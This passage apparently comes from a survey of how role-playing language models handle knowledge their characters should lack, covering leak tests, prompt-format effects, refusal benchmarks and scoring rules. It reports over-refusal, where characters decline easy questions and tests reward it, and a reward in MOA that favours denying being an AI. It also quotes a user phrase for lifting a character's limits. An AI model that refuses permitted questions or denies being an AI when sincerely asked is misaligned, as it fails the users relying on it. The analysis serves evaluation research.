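|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 99.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 8.0 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 43.4 | 78.3 | 93.8 |

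Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked, and their permitted use was about 99% or higher, so they were not declining everything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception. Its leak with the list of languages fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points when Zhang raised its reasoning effort from low to high, and its permitted use stayed at 100%. The flag that reduced leaks in the open-weight models increased Sonnet's leaks.

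Size alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked about as much as far smaller models. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 13.9 points for the smallest model to 82.7 for one with 9 billion parameters. Very small models may use less of what is in the prompt.

### The effect of prompt layout

Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the first study but only 4 in the early scenes of the second. To find out why, Zhang replaced parts of the second study's prompts (the general instructions, the character sheet, the layout of the scene record and the question) with the first study's versions. The table shows net use of unheard speech, in points, for five of the models.

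| Prompt | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | Falcon-H1-34B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study's prompt | 0 | 9 | 31 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New instructions | 0 | 10 | 26 | 9.9 | Not tested |
| New character sheet | 1 | 68 | 70 | 15.1 | 0 |
| New layout | 62 | 19 | 87 | 8.9 | 0 |
| New question | 14 | 9 | 100 | 9.4 | Not tested |
| All four changes | 100 | 78 | 100 | 13.0 | 21.4 |

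The layout alone raised Gemma's leak from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, the important change was the character sheet. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither of the two changes tested separately had any effect, but all four together did. The leak in the other four proprietary models never exceeded 1 point.

A test with a single format could therefore support almost any conclusion about Gemma. Gemma leaks far less than Qwen with the new character sheet but far more with the new layout, so the choice of format could even reverse their ranking. A developer would learn more by running the twin scenes in the format their own game uses, and a researcher comparing models needs several formats.

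Small changes in prompts often have large effects in other tests too. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between examples shifted accuracy by 30 percentage points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, recommends publishing the exact prompt template and reporting when reasonable changes to it reverse a ranking.

But the scoring can exaggerate this sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) finds that rigid scoring rules often mark correct answers as wrong because of their form, and that model rankings become much more stable when a judge model scores the answers. Zhang's program also follows fixed rules, but it agreed closely with human readers in both main studies, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 0 to 62 points.

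### Why models tell what the character missed

Zhang's title refers to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty people have in ignoring what they know when they think about someone who knows less. In a well-known experiment, people who knew where a violin had been moved were more likely to expect its owner to look there, even though the owner didn't know it had been moved. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven larger versions of the experiment and estimated the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.47. A human bias this small is weak evidence about models that reveal the hidden fact in most replies.

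Zhang suggests a different cause: models may continue a scene from the narrator's position because they are trained on fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things the characters miss. In a third study, Zhang asked models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character. Net use was only 6 points lower, at 76 for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the result would be the same if either instruction had little effect on the model.

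### Rules, reasoning and lists

The simplest remedy is to add a rule. In the third study, Zhang told the models that the character knew only what it could perceive and understand. This lowered net use by about 20 points, to a level still above 60, and lowered permitted use by 9 points. In the second study, permitted use rose with a written rule alongside the flag. A rule's effect on permitted use therefore seems to depend on its wording or on the rest of the prompt.

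Reasoning before the reply helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 but did little for most open-weight models. Across seven of them, it raised net use of speech in a language the character didn't know by only 0.8 points and lowered net use of speech the character couldn't hear by 8.5 points. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, whose net use of unheard speech fell from 73 points to 18 while its permitted use rose from 61% to 100%. GLM-4.7-Flash's net use of foreign speech rose from 63 points to 89. Its reasoning sometimes included the fact that the character didn't know the language, but its reply still used the content.

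Zhang also had models list what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from that list. In the first study, this cut net use by 64.7% on average and permitted use by only 2 points. When the lists were accurate, the method worked well, and four models leaked almost nothing. But GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists when the speech was in a foreign language, and six models often listed speech the character had not heard.

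### Giving the model only the character's view

The remaining remedy is to remove what the character could not perceive before the model receives the prompt, so the model doesn't have to decide what to ignore. A game can do this if it records who can perceive each event. Zhang's "character view" keeps every event the character can access and replaces the others with whatever the character could still observe. If Alex hides a glove out of sight, the model receives only "Alex appears to put something away." If he speaks Japanese to a character who doesn't know it, the model receives only the fact that he said something in Japanese.

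The next table compares this method with others in the second study. It averages results over the four kinds of hidden event for six open-weight models. In the third method, the model itself filters the scene before replying.

| Method | Net use (points) | Permitted use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 48 | 89 |
| Full scene with a written rule | 31 | 96 |
| Scene filtered by the model | 19 | 73 |
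| Hidden event removed | 0 | 87 |
| Character's view | 0 | 87 |

Some failures don't show in the averages. The written rule didn't help at all with foreign speech. Filtering by the model almost stopped leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but it also reduced characters' use of information they were allowed to use, by 29 points for foreign speech and 41 for private messages. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a Japanese sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese, so the character could no longer report what was said.

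Removing the event from the prompt prevents the leak as well as describing only what the character perceived, but it also removes things the character should know. In a test with four models, characters reported the part they could observe in 32% of replies when the event was removed and in 100% when the prompt described their view of it. Their view therefore gives them a reason for not knowing the rest, so a character who saw Alex put something away can say so and add that they didn't see what it was.

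Some systems already keep information that a character could not perceive out of the prompt. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a nine-player game of Werewolf, in which a few players are secretly werewolves. The game engine stores the true roles and sends each player's model only what that player may see. A werewolf's model, for example, receives the names of the other werewolves. They describe this as "a code-level boundary rather than a prompt-level instruction".

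Simulated conversations can go less smoothly when each character knows only its own information. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared conversations written by one model that saw both characters' private goals with conversations between two models that each saw only their own. The single model's characters achieved more of their goals, and people found their conversations more natural. When bargaining, they always reached a deal, while the separate characters tended to walk away if agreement looked unlikely. Someone who used the single-model simulation to study negotiation would overestimate how often people agree.

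The character's view also depends on an accurate record of who perceived what. Zhang's scenes always had one, but they were short, built from templates and limited to a single hidden fact. A long story with many characters may have no such record, and a model may not be able to produce one. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) reports that most leading models performed almost at random when tracking what story characters knew.

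When a model has to work out the character's view itself, it may do better to keep the whole story in the prompt than to delete the events hidden from the character. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) had models write out what a character did and didn't know, then reason towards an answer with the full story still available. On one set of questions about mistaken beliefs, GPT-3.5 scored 86.0% this way and 70.4% when it deleted the hidden events first. GPT-4o scored 96.5% this way and 91.5% with deletion. These questions had fixed answers, so the gains may not carry over to free conversation, where Zhang's characters often leaked information even when the prompt spelled out what they hadn't understood.

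Zhang's hidden facts were arbitrary pairings of objects and places, so a model could not learn them without seeing the sentence that stated them. Filtering the prompt is less reliable with a famous novel, because the model may have learned the plot in training. This may partly explain why Tang and colleagues' system still answered some questions it should have declined, despite its limits on retrieval.

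## When declining fails the user

A character who declines questions outside its knowledge is faithful to the story, but sometimes the user simply wants the information. The family who used an AI version of Zhang Xuefeng to choose courses needed this year's admissions plans, which he did not live to use. A student who asks Newton about satellites the night before a physics exam may like his manner but mainly needs a correct answer.

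Other users want the anachronism. Someone who asks a model playing Shakespeare for a sonnet about a dead phone battery knows that Shakespeare never owned a phone, and the joke depends on his writing it anyway. If the model replies in character that it knows of no such device, the reply is accurate for Shakespeare's era but denies the user the joke they asked for.

A refusal can also stop the story if it leaves the player with nothing to do next. For example, a player might ask a guard what lies beyond the mountains and hear only that he doesn't know. If the guard adds that a pedlar at the inn came over the pass last week, he stays within his character's knowledge and gives the player someone to ask.

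Declining is most harmful when the user sincerely asks a question whose answer matters outside the fiction, such as one about their health or whether they are talking to a real person. Better writing can keep a refusal from stalling the conversation, but even a well-written claim of ignorance from a model playing Caesar is a bad reply to someone who needs an ambulance.

### Adding narration instead of refusing

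One early alternative to refusal was to change the scene so that the character could respond. *RoleBreak* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared refusal-based methods with Narrator Mode, which adds narration to supply the context a question lacks. The paper reported that narration reduced character hallucination more than refusal did, and produced replies that better fitted both the character and the question and made the story more coherent.

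If a user asks Caesar about smartphones, for instance, a narrator might describe a stranger laying a slab of glowing glass on his table. Caesar can look at it, distrust it and ask whether it carries messages to Gaul. The user gets a scene instead of a refusal, and Caesar still knows nothing about smartphones beyond what he sees.

Narration suits a user who wants to play with the anachronism. It does little to help someone who wants to know how a smartphone works, and it would be a bad idea in a detective game, where inventing a new object could create a false clue. The narrator can also leak outside knowledge, as the one in the *Toy Story* game did by naming Buzz Lightyear.

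### Answering, refusing and trying

Most of the tests described so far accept only one kind of response to an out-of-scope question. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RoleMRC*, added another, in which the character admits that a question is beyond it and then tries to answer. (This is a different Lu from the one behind Ditto.)

GPT-4o expanded one-sentence descriptions of people, such as a local business owner interested in economic trends, into 10,200 profiles covering each person's skills, way of speaking, background and limits. One is of Evan Brightcode, a web developer who works on the parts of a site that visitors see. According to his profile, his expertise does not extend to servers, and he may not give in-depth advice on databases.

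Lu and colleagues also gave each character passages to read. These came from a large collection of questions paired with passages, only some of which contain the answer. They used a search program to find the questions closest to each character's profile and furthest from it, and counted the closest as within the character's knowledge and the furthest as beyond it. For Evan, the closest question is what a full-stack developer is, and the furthest is which foods raise blood platelet counts.

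| Subject | Do the passages contain the answer? | Expected reply | Name in RoleMRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the profile | Yes | Gives the answer in the character's style | Answer |
| Close to the profile | No | Explains that the passages don't give an answer | No answer |
| Far from the profile | Yes | Says it is beyond the character's knowledge and skills | Refusal |
| Far from the profile | Yes | Says the same, then tries to answer | Attempt |

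There are 2,000 single training examples of each kind, and 2,000 pairs of a better and a worse reply. Including ordinary conversations and some more complicated instructions, the whole training set has about 24,000 single examples and 14,000 pairs. Another 1,400 examples are for testing.

The last two rows of the table describe the same situation, so a character can't tell from the question whether to refuse or to try. Trying would be better for many users. Evan could warn the user that he is not a doctor and then report the information about food in the passages. This works because Evan knows what blood is, even though he lacks expertise. Caesar could hardly attempt a question about smartphones this way, since he doesn't know what the word means.

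### A distant subject is not always an unknown one

The search program measures how similar a subject is to a profile, which is a poor guide to what a person knows. Lu and colleagues give the example of Jessica Thompson, a resilient local business owner. The question closest to her profile is about resilience, and the furthest is about converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, so the conversion counts as beyond her knowledge. But many business owners can convert temperatures, and anyone could do it with a passage explaining how.

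If Jessica declines an easy question, she fails the user, but the test rewards her. This is ordinary over-refusal. RoleMRC therefore tests whether a character keeps to its own subject more than whether it respects the limits of its era or world. A company may want a customer-service character to keep to its subject, but that is not a good reason for a person to claim ignorance.

### When the user lifts the limit

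Lu and colleagues also tested what happens when the user won't accept a refusal and gives the character an instruction such as "Let your knowledge be boundless, answer the last question again." The character should now try to answer if it declined because the subject was beyond its knowledge, but should decline again if the passages did not contain the answer.

A character's ignorance can sound the same in conversation as the model's own. Evan's ignorance of medicine is part of the fiction, and a user who no longer enjoys it can set it aside. But if the model itself lacks the answer, telling Evan that he knows everything only encourages it to make something up.

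Whether users should be able to lift a character's limits depends on the product. In a private conversation, the fiction exists for the user's benefit, so there is little reason to stop them from lifting the limits. In a murder mystery, doing so would let a player learn the killer's identity by asking any character. RoleMRC also includes system-wide restrictions, such as an instruction to answer only questions about the weather. A character must then decline all other questions, even those within its own expertise.

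GPT-4 Turbo judged each reply as right or wrong. The table shows the percentage right on four parts of the test.

| Model | Answers or refuses correctly | Keeps the character's style | Responds correctly when the user insists | Follows a system restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.17 | 32.25 | 61.25 | 35.71 |
| GPT-4o | 67.67 | 77.50 | 54.75 | 28.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.33 | 83.50 | 51.00 | 19.05 |
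| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.17 | 84.50 | 48.75 | 9.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on single replies | 67.83 | 67.25 | 91.50 | 73.81 |
| The same, then trained on pairs | 74.67 | 97.00 | 90.50 | 83.33 |

The untrained models had trouble with insistent users. Half the conversations for this part come from cases that call for an attempt, and half from cases that call for another refusal. If the test keeps that balance, a model that always or never gave in would score about 50%. GPT-4o and both untrained Llama models scored within five points of that.

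Training raised this score above 90% but hardly changed how well the small Llama model chose between answering and refusing. Even after both stages of training, it scored below the untrained 70B model. A few thousand examples can teach a model what to do when a user insists, but they help less with deciding whether a temperature conversion is beyond a business owner's knowledge, perhaps because there is no sensible rule to learn.

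The second stage of training mostly improved style. Lu and colleagues paired plain replies with versions of the same content in the character's voice, and marked the in-character versions as better. This teaches a model to refuse in character rather than flatly, but teaches it little about when to refuse. The scores for system restrictions are less reliable than the others because they seem to be based on only 42 questions (all are multiples of 1/42).

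Under the judge's instructions, a reply scores 1 if it correctly answers a question within the character's knowledge or refuses one beyond it, and 0 if it does the reverse. A correct answer to a question beyond the character's knowledge scores 1 only if the model was required to answer. A character who tries to answer such a question without being required to should therefore score 0, even though the training data includes thousands of these attempts as good replies.

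### Turning the rule into a reward

*MOA*, from December 2025, uses almost the same rule to train models. Its judge gives the same score, 0, for answering a question beyond the character's range and for refusing one within it, with the same exception when an answer is required. The rest of the scale, up to 5, mostly measures consistency with the character. For example, a reply that confidently invents a fact missing from the character's profile gets 2.

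The judge uses a reference reply to decide whether a question is within the character's knowledge. If the reference answers the question, the model should too. This is risky with data from RoleMRC, where the reference for a question far from the character's profile may either refuse or attempt an answer. The judge could penalise one character for refusing and another for answering, even though the two questions are equally far from their profiles.

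The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to the same question and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. GPT-4o gives each reply separate scores for basic dialogue, knowledge and style. Adding these up can hide what went wrong. Suppose that one reply refuses correctly in a flat voice and another leaks in a perfect one:

| Reply | Dialogue | Knowledge | Style | Total |
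|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal in a flat voice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Leak in the character's voice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The totals are equal, so training would favour neither. MOA avoids this by changing the weight of each score as training goes on. It fits a straight line to the recent averages for each score d and uses the line to predict the current average. The difference between the actual average and the prediction is

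u_d = actual average − predicted average

The weight of each score is then

w_d = exp(βu_d) ÷ Σ exp(βu_j)

where the sum covers all the scores and β controls how strongly the weights respond. The score that has risen furthest above its own trend gets the most weight. If knowledge had a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, the flat refusal would get 0.75 and the leak 0.5, so training would favour the refusal.

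The method also ignores replies that do badly on the most heavily weighted score but well overall. The further a remaining reply scores above its group's average, the more strongly training encourages it. Each group has 15 replies from the model and one from GPT-4o, which serves as a stronger example. Before replying, the model writes out what the character feels, knows and wants.

The method helps a model learn several conflicting goals, but it doesn't determine which matters most to a user. It doesn't rank knowledge above style, so if style were improving fastest, the weights would temporarily favour an answer that leaks knowledge the character shouldn't have.

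The next table shows scores on the RoleMRC test before and after this training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models had already trained on example replies.

| Model | Answers or refuses correctly | Keeps the character's style | Responds correctly when the user insists | Follows a system restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.46 to 0.69 | 0.35 to 0.70 | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.49 to 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.88 to 0.93 |
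| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.99 | 0.68 to 0.58 | 0.95 to 0.81 |

Both Qwen models improved on every measure. Llama learned to speak almost perfectly in character, but it barely improved at choosing when to refuse and got worse at handling insistent users and system restrictions. Its average score still rose from 0.61 to 0.71, so a developer who checked only the average would miss these two drops.

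*MOA* reports that the trained Qwen3 8B beat GPT-4o by 21% on average. That figure uses an average of 0.62 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's five published scores average 0.59, which would make the lead about 26%. GPT-4o's scores in *MOA* also differ greatly from those Lu and colleagues published, and the two papers used different judges, so comparisons make sense only within each paper.

GPT-4o wrote some of the training replies, scored the rest and judged the final test, so the test may have favoured the trained models. On PersonaGym, another role-playing test, using a different model for the rewards lowered the average score only from 4.75 to 4.69 out of 5. The small drop is reassuring about the method in general, but PersonaGym does not measure whether characters refuse the right questions.

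A model can learn to sound like a character without learning when that character should answer. Qwen3 8B chose correctly between answering and refusing 71% of the time when trained with a reward for knowledge alone, but only 46% when trained with a reward for style alone. With insistent users, the style-trained model chose correctly 39% of the time, down from 66% before training.

### Game characters that refuse well but know little

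A character can also refuse what it should and still fail to answer users' questions. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, from September 2026, describes small models for playing characters in a game based on a novel. A judge gives each reply 0 or 1 for safety refusals, meaning declining sexual requests, avoiding political topics and resisting attempts to make the character break its role. A separate 0 or 1 records whether the model correctly answers a question about the game's world.

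| Stage of training, 8B model | Resists breaking the role (%) | Avoids politics (%) | Declines sexual requests (%) | Knows its world (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.49 | 81.95 | 95.20 | 1.90 |
| Trained on example conversations | 73.51 | 97.74 | 97.87 | 38.10 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.68 | 97.36 | 98.16 | 34.29 |
| After first distillation | 78.50 | 98.21 | 98.40 | 9.52 |
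| After second distillation | 79.37 | 97.39 | 97.87 | 32.86 |

Training damaged some of the model's general abilities, so in the distillation stages the original model learns role-playing from the trained one, with the aim of keeping those abilities. After the first distillation stage, the model had its best scores for avoiding politics and declining sexual requests, but it correctly answered fewer than one in ten questions about its own world. For example, a player might ask a villager for the name of the next village and not get it. The final version correctly answers about a third of the questions about its world.

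Like Zhang's permitted use, the knowledge score detects a model that refuses well but can't answer. However, it gives 0 both to a character who admits ignorance and to one who makes something up, so the remaining two-thirds of the replies could be honest refusals, fabrications or a mixture. Players would react very differently to an honest refusal than to a fabrication.

The reinforcement learning stage also discourages a character from repeating itself, which bears on dead-end refusals. A reply earns a reward only if it has the right format, a reasonable length and no sentence too similar to one the character has already used. The similarity of two sentences, a and b, is

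J(a, b) = |G(a) ∩ G(b)| ÷ |G(a) ∪ G(b)|

where G is the set of all pairs of neighbouring characters in a sentence. It is the number of pairs the sentences share, divided by the number that appear in either. Anything above 0.4 costs the model the whole reward. A guard who twice said "I know nothing of what lies beyond the mountains" would have a similarity of 1 and get nothing the second time.

This stage raised the 8B model's variety score from 88.08% to 98.04% with the game's characters. The rule can stop a character from repeating the same excuse, but a reworded refusal can leave the user with just as little to respond to. Neither the rewards nor the tests measure whether a conversation is enjoyable. The KuaiRP report acknowledges this as a limitation, since being interesting often matters more than being accurate in role-play.

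### What companies allow a character not to know

Companies that run these models also have written rules about their behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, describes how the company intends its models to behave, so it isn't evidence that every character behaves that way.

OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec includes an example in which a developer tells the model to play a maths tutor and not give the student the full answer. If the student asks for it anyway, the developer's instruction takes precedence. By the same logic, the developer of a history game could limit Caesar to knowledge of his own era even when a player tells him to ignore that limit. The example shows that the developer sets the limit, but it doesn't show how a character should portray ignorance, because the tutor knows the answer and is withholding it.

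According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The summary does not mention role-play, where being clear is harder because the character and the model have different limits. Caesar can't explain a smartphone, but the model playing him can, and a user who sees only Caesar's reply might not realise this.

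Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets companies give Claude a persona with its own name and personality, and it does not count role-play set up by a user as lying. Claude can therefore play a character with limited knowledge, such as a Caesar who has never seen a smartphone. But it should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely, and it should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

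Anthropic's rule conflicts with the reward in *MOA*, which reserves its top score for replies that do not acknowledge being an AI, even when the user really wants to know. Training a model on this scale would reward it for staying in character when the rule requires honesty.

Emergencies also override the role. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the company using it has instructed. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced rules for users aged 13 to 17, including directing them to emergency services. A system playing a medieval character should still tell a user who needs an ambulance to call one, even though the character would never have heard of it.

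### Who the question is for

These rules make the most sense if some questions are for the character and others are for the system behind it. When a user asks Caesar what he thinks of smartphones, the interesting answer is Caesar's, and it should reflect the limits of his knowledge. But his opinion is irrelevant if the user asks whether a real person is typing. The same distinction applies to the insistent users in RoleMRC, since a user who tells Evan to forget his limits is no longer asking what a web developer would know.

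The wording of a question doesn't always show whether the user is asking it in character or sincerely. A user who asks "Are you real?" may be playing a frightened villager who has met a ghost, or may be lonely and starting to wonder. The conversation so far usually helps distinguish the two, but not always.

A user has spent half an hour role-playing a conversation with a herbalist in a medieval village, and then writes, "My chest has been tight since this morning and my left arm is numb. What should I take?" The user could be playing a sick villager, or could be describing real symptoms of a heart attack.

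Suppose a user asks a herbalist character about chest pain. If the question is part of the story, she can recommend a tea, because she has seen chest pain before and the medical error fits her character. If the user is asking about real chest pain, the tea could delay treatment, and an in-character refusal would be no better. The limits of the character's knowledge therefore can't determine how the model should respond, since answering and declining in character would both fail this user.

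When a user describes symptoms of an emergency to a model playing a herbalist, and the model can't tell whether they are part of the story, it should step out of the role. Doing so briefly spoils the mood if the user was only playing, but staying in the role could be fatal if the user was serious. The model should say plainly that anyone with these symptoms needs to call emergency services now, and ask whether they are part of the story. If they are, it can resume the role.

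When less is at stake, the character can give more of the answer. The student who asks Newton about satellites before an exam may also want an answer from the model, but Newton can still give a good one. He imagined a cannonball fired from a mountain so fast that it fell around the Earth without landing, which is how a satellite stays up. He can explain that in his own voice, and the model can add the modern details in a note outside the role.

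## How the scoring rules judge the same replies

If a user asks a model playing Shakespeare what he does when his smartphone battery dies, the model can decline well or badly, dodge the question, or answer it. The seven replies below are invented examples.

| Kind of reply | Shakespeare's reply |
|---|---|
| In-character refusal with a reason | "A smartphone? I have met no such thing in Stratford or in London. The batteries I know are made of cannon. What does yours do?" |
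| Flat refusal | "I cannot answer that question." |
| Refusal as an AI | "As an AI playing Shakespeare, I shouldn't know what a smartphone is." |
| Evasion | "All things must die, friend. But come, have you seen my new comedy?" |
| Leak | "I plug it into its charger and wait for the screen to light up." |
| Fabrication | "I pour in a little lamp oil, and by morning it burns again." |
| Denial that leaks | "I know nothing of smartphones, nor of the chargers that revive them." |

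The leak and the fabrication both imply that he owns a phone, but only the leak tells the user how phones really work.

### Five rules applied to seven replies

The next table shows how each reply would score under the rules of five tests. Nobody has run these replies through the tests' actual judges. An asterisk marks a score that depends on how one reads the rule. The other scores follow fairly directly from the rule's wording or from a similar published example.

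| Reply | Ditto | TimeChara | RoleKE-Bench | RoleRef (0–2) | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-character refusal with a reason | Pass | Pass | Pass | 2 | Pass* |
| Flat refusal | Pass | Pass | Fail* | 2 | Pass |
| Refusal as an AI | Pass | Fail* | Fail | 2 | Pass* |
| Evasion | Fail* | Pass | Fail | 0* | No match* |
| Leak | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 | Fail* |
| Fabrication | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 | Fail* |
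| Denial that leaks | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1* | Pass* |

Some of the rules need adapting to score these replies. *TimeChara* has no questions about smartphones, so its column uses an assumed label under which Shakespeare should not know about them or reveal anything about them. The RoleRef column uses only RoleRef's scale for refusing to answer. CHARM accepts only a choice from a list, so its column matches each reply to the nearest option.

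All five rules accept the refusal with a reason and reject the leak and the fabrication. The rules give different results for the other four replies because they test for different things. Ditto's judge, RoleRef's refusal scale and CHARM check whether the character declines. *TimeChara*'s judge checks whether the character shows knowledge he shouldn't have, and RoleKE-Bench's also checks whether he sounds puzzled.

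The flat refusal is the only correct option in CHARM, but it fails under RoleKE-Bench because Shakespeare shows neither confusion nor curiosity. The asterisk is there because Zhang and colleagues also describe the task more loosely, as expressing confusion or refusing, which a flat refusal would satisfy. Ditto has a similar inconsistency. Lu and colleagues write that the judge should decide whether the model "truthfully expresses its lack of knowledge", which the flat refusal doesn't do. But they actually instruct the judge to accept a refusal for any reason, so the flat refusal passes.

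The reply that refuses as an AI passes wherever the rule requires only a refusal. It probably fails under *TimeChara*'s rule because the speaker clearly knows that Shakespeare shouldn't know about smartphones. A judge might instead decide that the AI is speaking for itself, so Shakespeare has revealed nothing.

Evasion passes only under *TimeChara*'s rule. This makes sense for a test about spoilers, since changing the subject reveals none. Under the other rules evasion should usually fail, although a lenient judge could count it as a refusal. RoleRef's judge might give it 1 instead of 0 if it took the evasion as a sign that Shakespeare recognised the problem.

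The rules disagree most about the reply in which Shakespeare denies knowledge but also reveals it. Ditto's judge would probably pass it, as it passed Edward III's remark about wars "centuries later". It fails under *TimeChara*'s rule because Shakespeare mentions chargers, and under RoleKE-Bench's because he is too familiar with them. RoleRef's scale puts it in the middle, although a judge who noticed only the denial could give it 2. In CHARM, a model that reasoned this way would pick the option to abstain, so its knowledge of the charger would not affect the score.

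A model that gave a flat refusal every time would therefore get full marks on these questions under four of the rules and none under RoleKE-Bench's. A model that always changed the subject would get full marks only under *TimeChara*'s. Researchers who report that a model "refuses 90% of out-of-scope questions" need to say which of these replies they count as refusals.

Han and colleagues plan to extend CHARM to open conversation, where characters could express uncertainty, ask for clarification or answer in part. The first Shakespeare could then get credit for asking what a smartphone does. CHARM would also need a rule for scoring replies that a fixed list of answers excludes.

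### What a good refusal contains

In RoleRAG, Wang and colleagues ask for a logical and explicit refusal. The seven replies help make this criterion more precise.

| Criterion | Reply that breaks it | Needed to pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The character's ignorance is unmistakable | Flat refusal, evasion | Yes |
| The reply reveals nothing forbidden | Leak, denial that leaks | Yes |
| The reply invents no answer | Fabrication | Yes |
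| The reason fits the character's world | "Smartphones are beyond my era" | Only if the character gives a reason |
| The voice holds | Refusal as an AI | The character must stay in the role, but style is a matter of quality |
| The conversation can continue | Flat refusal | No |

The first three criteria are necessary because breaking any of them misleads the user about what Shakespeare knows. A single sentence can meet all three, such as "I know not what you mean by a smartphone." Shakespeare can repeat the user's word because that reveals nothing new. "I own no smartphone" is less clear, since a man who has seen smartphones could also say it.

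A reply doesn't have to give a reason for declining, but a bad reason, such as "beyond my era", can make a passing reply fail. The remark about cannon works better because a battery in Shakespeare's day was a group of guns, so he misunderstands the question as a real Elizabethan might.

A reply needs to stay in character only when the question is meant for Shakespeare and not for the system playing him. An in-character reply can pass in plain modern English, though it will be less convincing.

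The last criterion matters most for enjoyment. The question at the end of the first reply gives the user something to do, such as explaining a smartphone to a playwright. But a model that ended every refusal with a question would soon be tiresome, so the scoring should reward a closing question but not require it.

### Pass or fail, or a scale

A pass-or-fail score is easy to check, because a person can read the reply and the rule and say whether the judge was right. It is also easy to compare across models, because 70% means that seven replies in ten met the rule. However, very different replies get the same score. The leak gives the user correct advice about charging a phone and the fabrication tells them to put oil in the phone, but both fail.

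A graded scale can separate a dull refusal from a lively one, but it also gives partial credit for failures. On RoleRef's refusal scale, two denials that leak average 1, the same as one clean refusal and one outright leak. A developer who saw only the average couldn't tell which pair of replies the model had given.

Graded scores also depend on what else the judge is rating. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present *FURINA*, a system for building role-playing tests. They argue against scoring every quality of a reply at once, because many replies give little evidence about some qualities. In their test, the judge picks one quality for each reply and compares the reply with another model's on a five-point scale. This stops a good speaking style from raising the knowledge score.

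But the result can then depend on which quality the judge chooses. One of the five qualities is "factual recall", which rewards general knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply. If the judge chose it for the smartphone question, it might prefer the Shakespeare who mentions a charger. Another quality penalises robotic or repetitive replies, so it would count against the flat refusal but not against the mention of a charger. Wu and colleagues also found that reasoning improved models' role-playing overall while increasing their hallucinations, and a single overall score would not show the increase in hallucinations.

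A better method is to combine the two kinds of score. A judge first decides whether the reply meets the necessary criteria. A reply that fails gets 0, and one that passes gets a grade for quality. Suppose the grade has three points, one each for a fitting reason, a convincing voice and a way to continue the conversation. Two imaginary models each answer ten out-of-scope questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
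|---|---|---|
| Clean refusals | 4, worth 3 points each | 9, worth 2 points each |
| Leaks | 6, worth 2 points each for voice and conversation | 1, worth 1 point for voice |
| Average quality, counting every reply | (12 + 12) ÷ 10 = 2.4 | (18 + 1) ÷ 10 = 1.9 |
| Average quality, with leaks set to 0 | 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 | 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8 |
| Share of replies that pass | 40% | 90% |
| Average quality of the clean refusals | 3 | 2 |

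Removing the pass-or-fail step changes the winner from Model B to Model A, because Model A's replies are charming even though they leak. The last two rows are more useful than either average because they show that Model A's developers need to work on its leaks and Model B's developers on its writing.

Under this method, if the judge wrongly fails an excellent refusal, the reply loses all its points, whereas on an ordinary scale it might lose only one. The pass-or-fail step therefore needs plain criteria and regular checks by people. It also helps to record whether each failure was a leak, a fabrication or an evasion.

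### Including questions the character can answer

Even a good scoring rule can mislead if the test has the wrong mix of in-scope and out-of-scope questions. A model that always declines can get a perfect score when every question is out of scope, and a model that never declines can score almost as well when few questions are out of scope.

The remedy is to score answerable and out-of-scope questions separately and, if a single number is needed, to combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, as Tang and colleagues do in KBF-QA. If a is the percentage of answerable questions the character answers correctly and d is the percentage of out-of-scope questions it declines properly, the plain mean is (a + d) ÷ 2 and the equally weighted harmonic mean is 2ad ÷ (a + d).

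| Model | Answers correctly (%) | Declines properly (%) | Plain mean (%) | Harmonic mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
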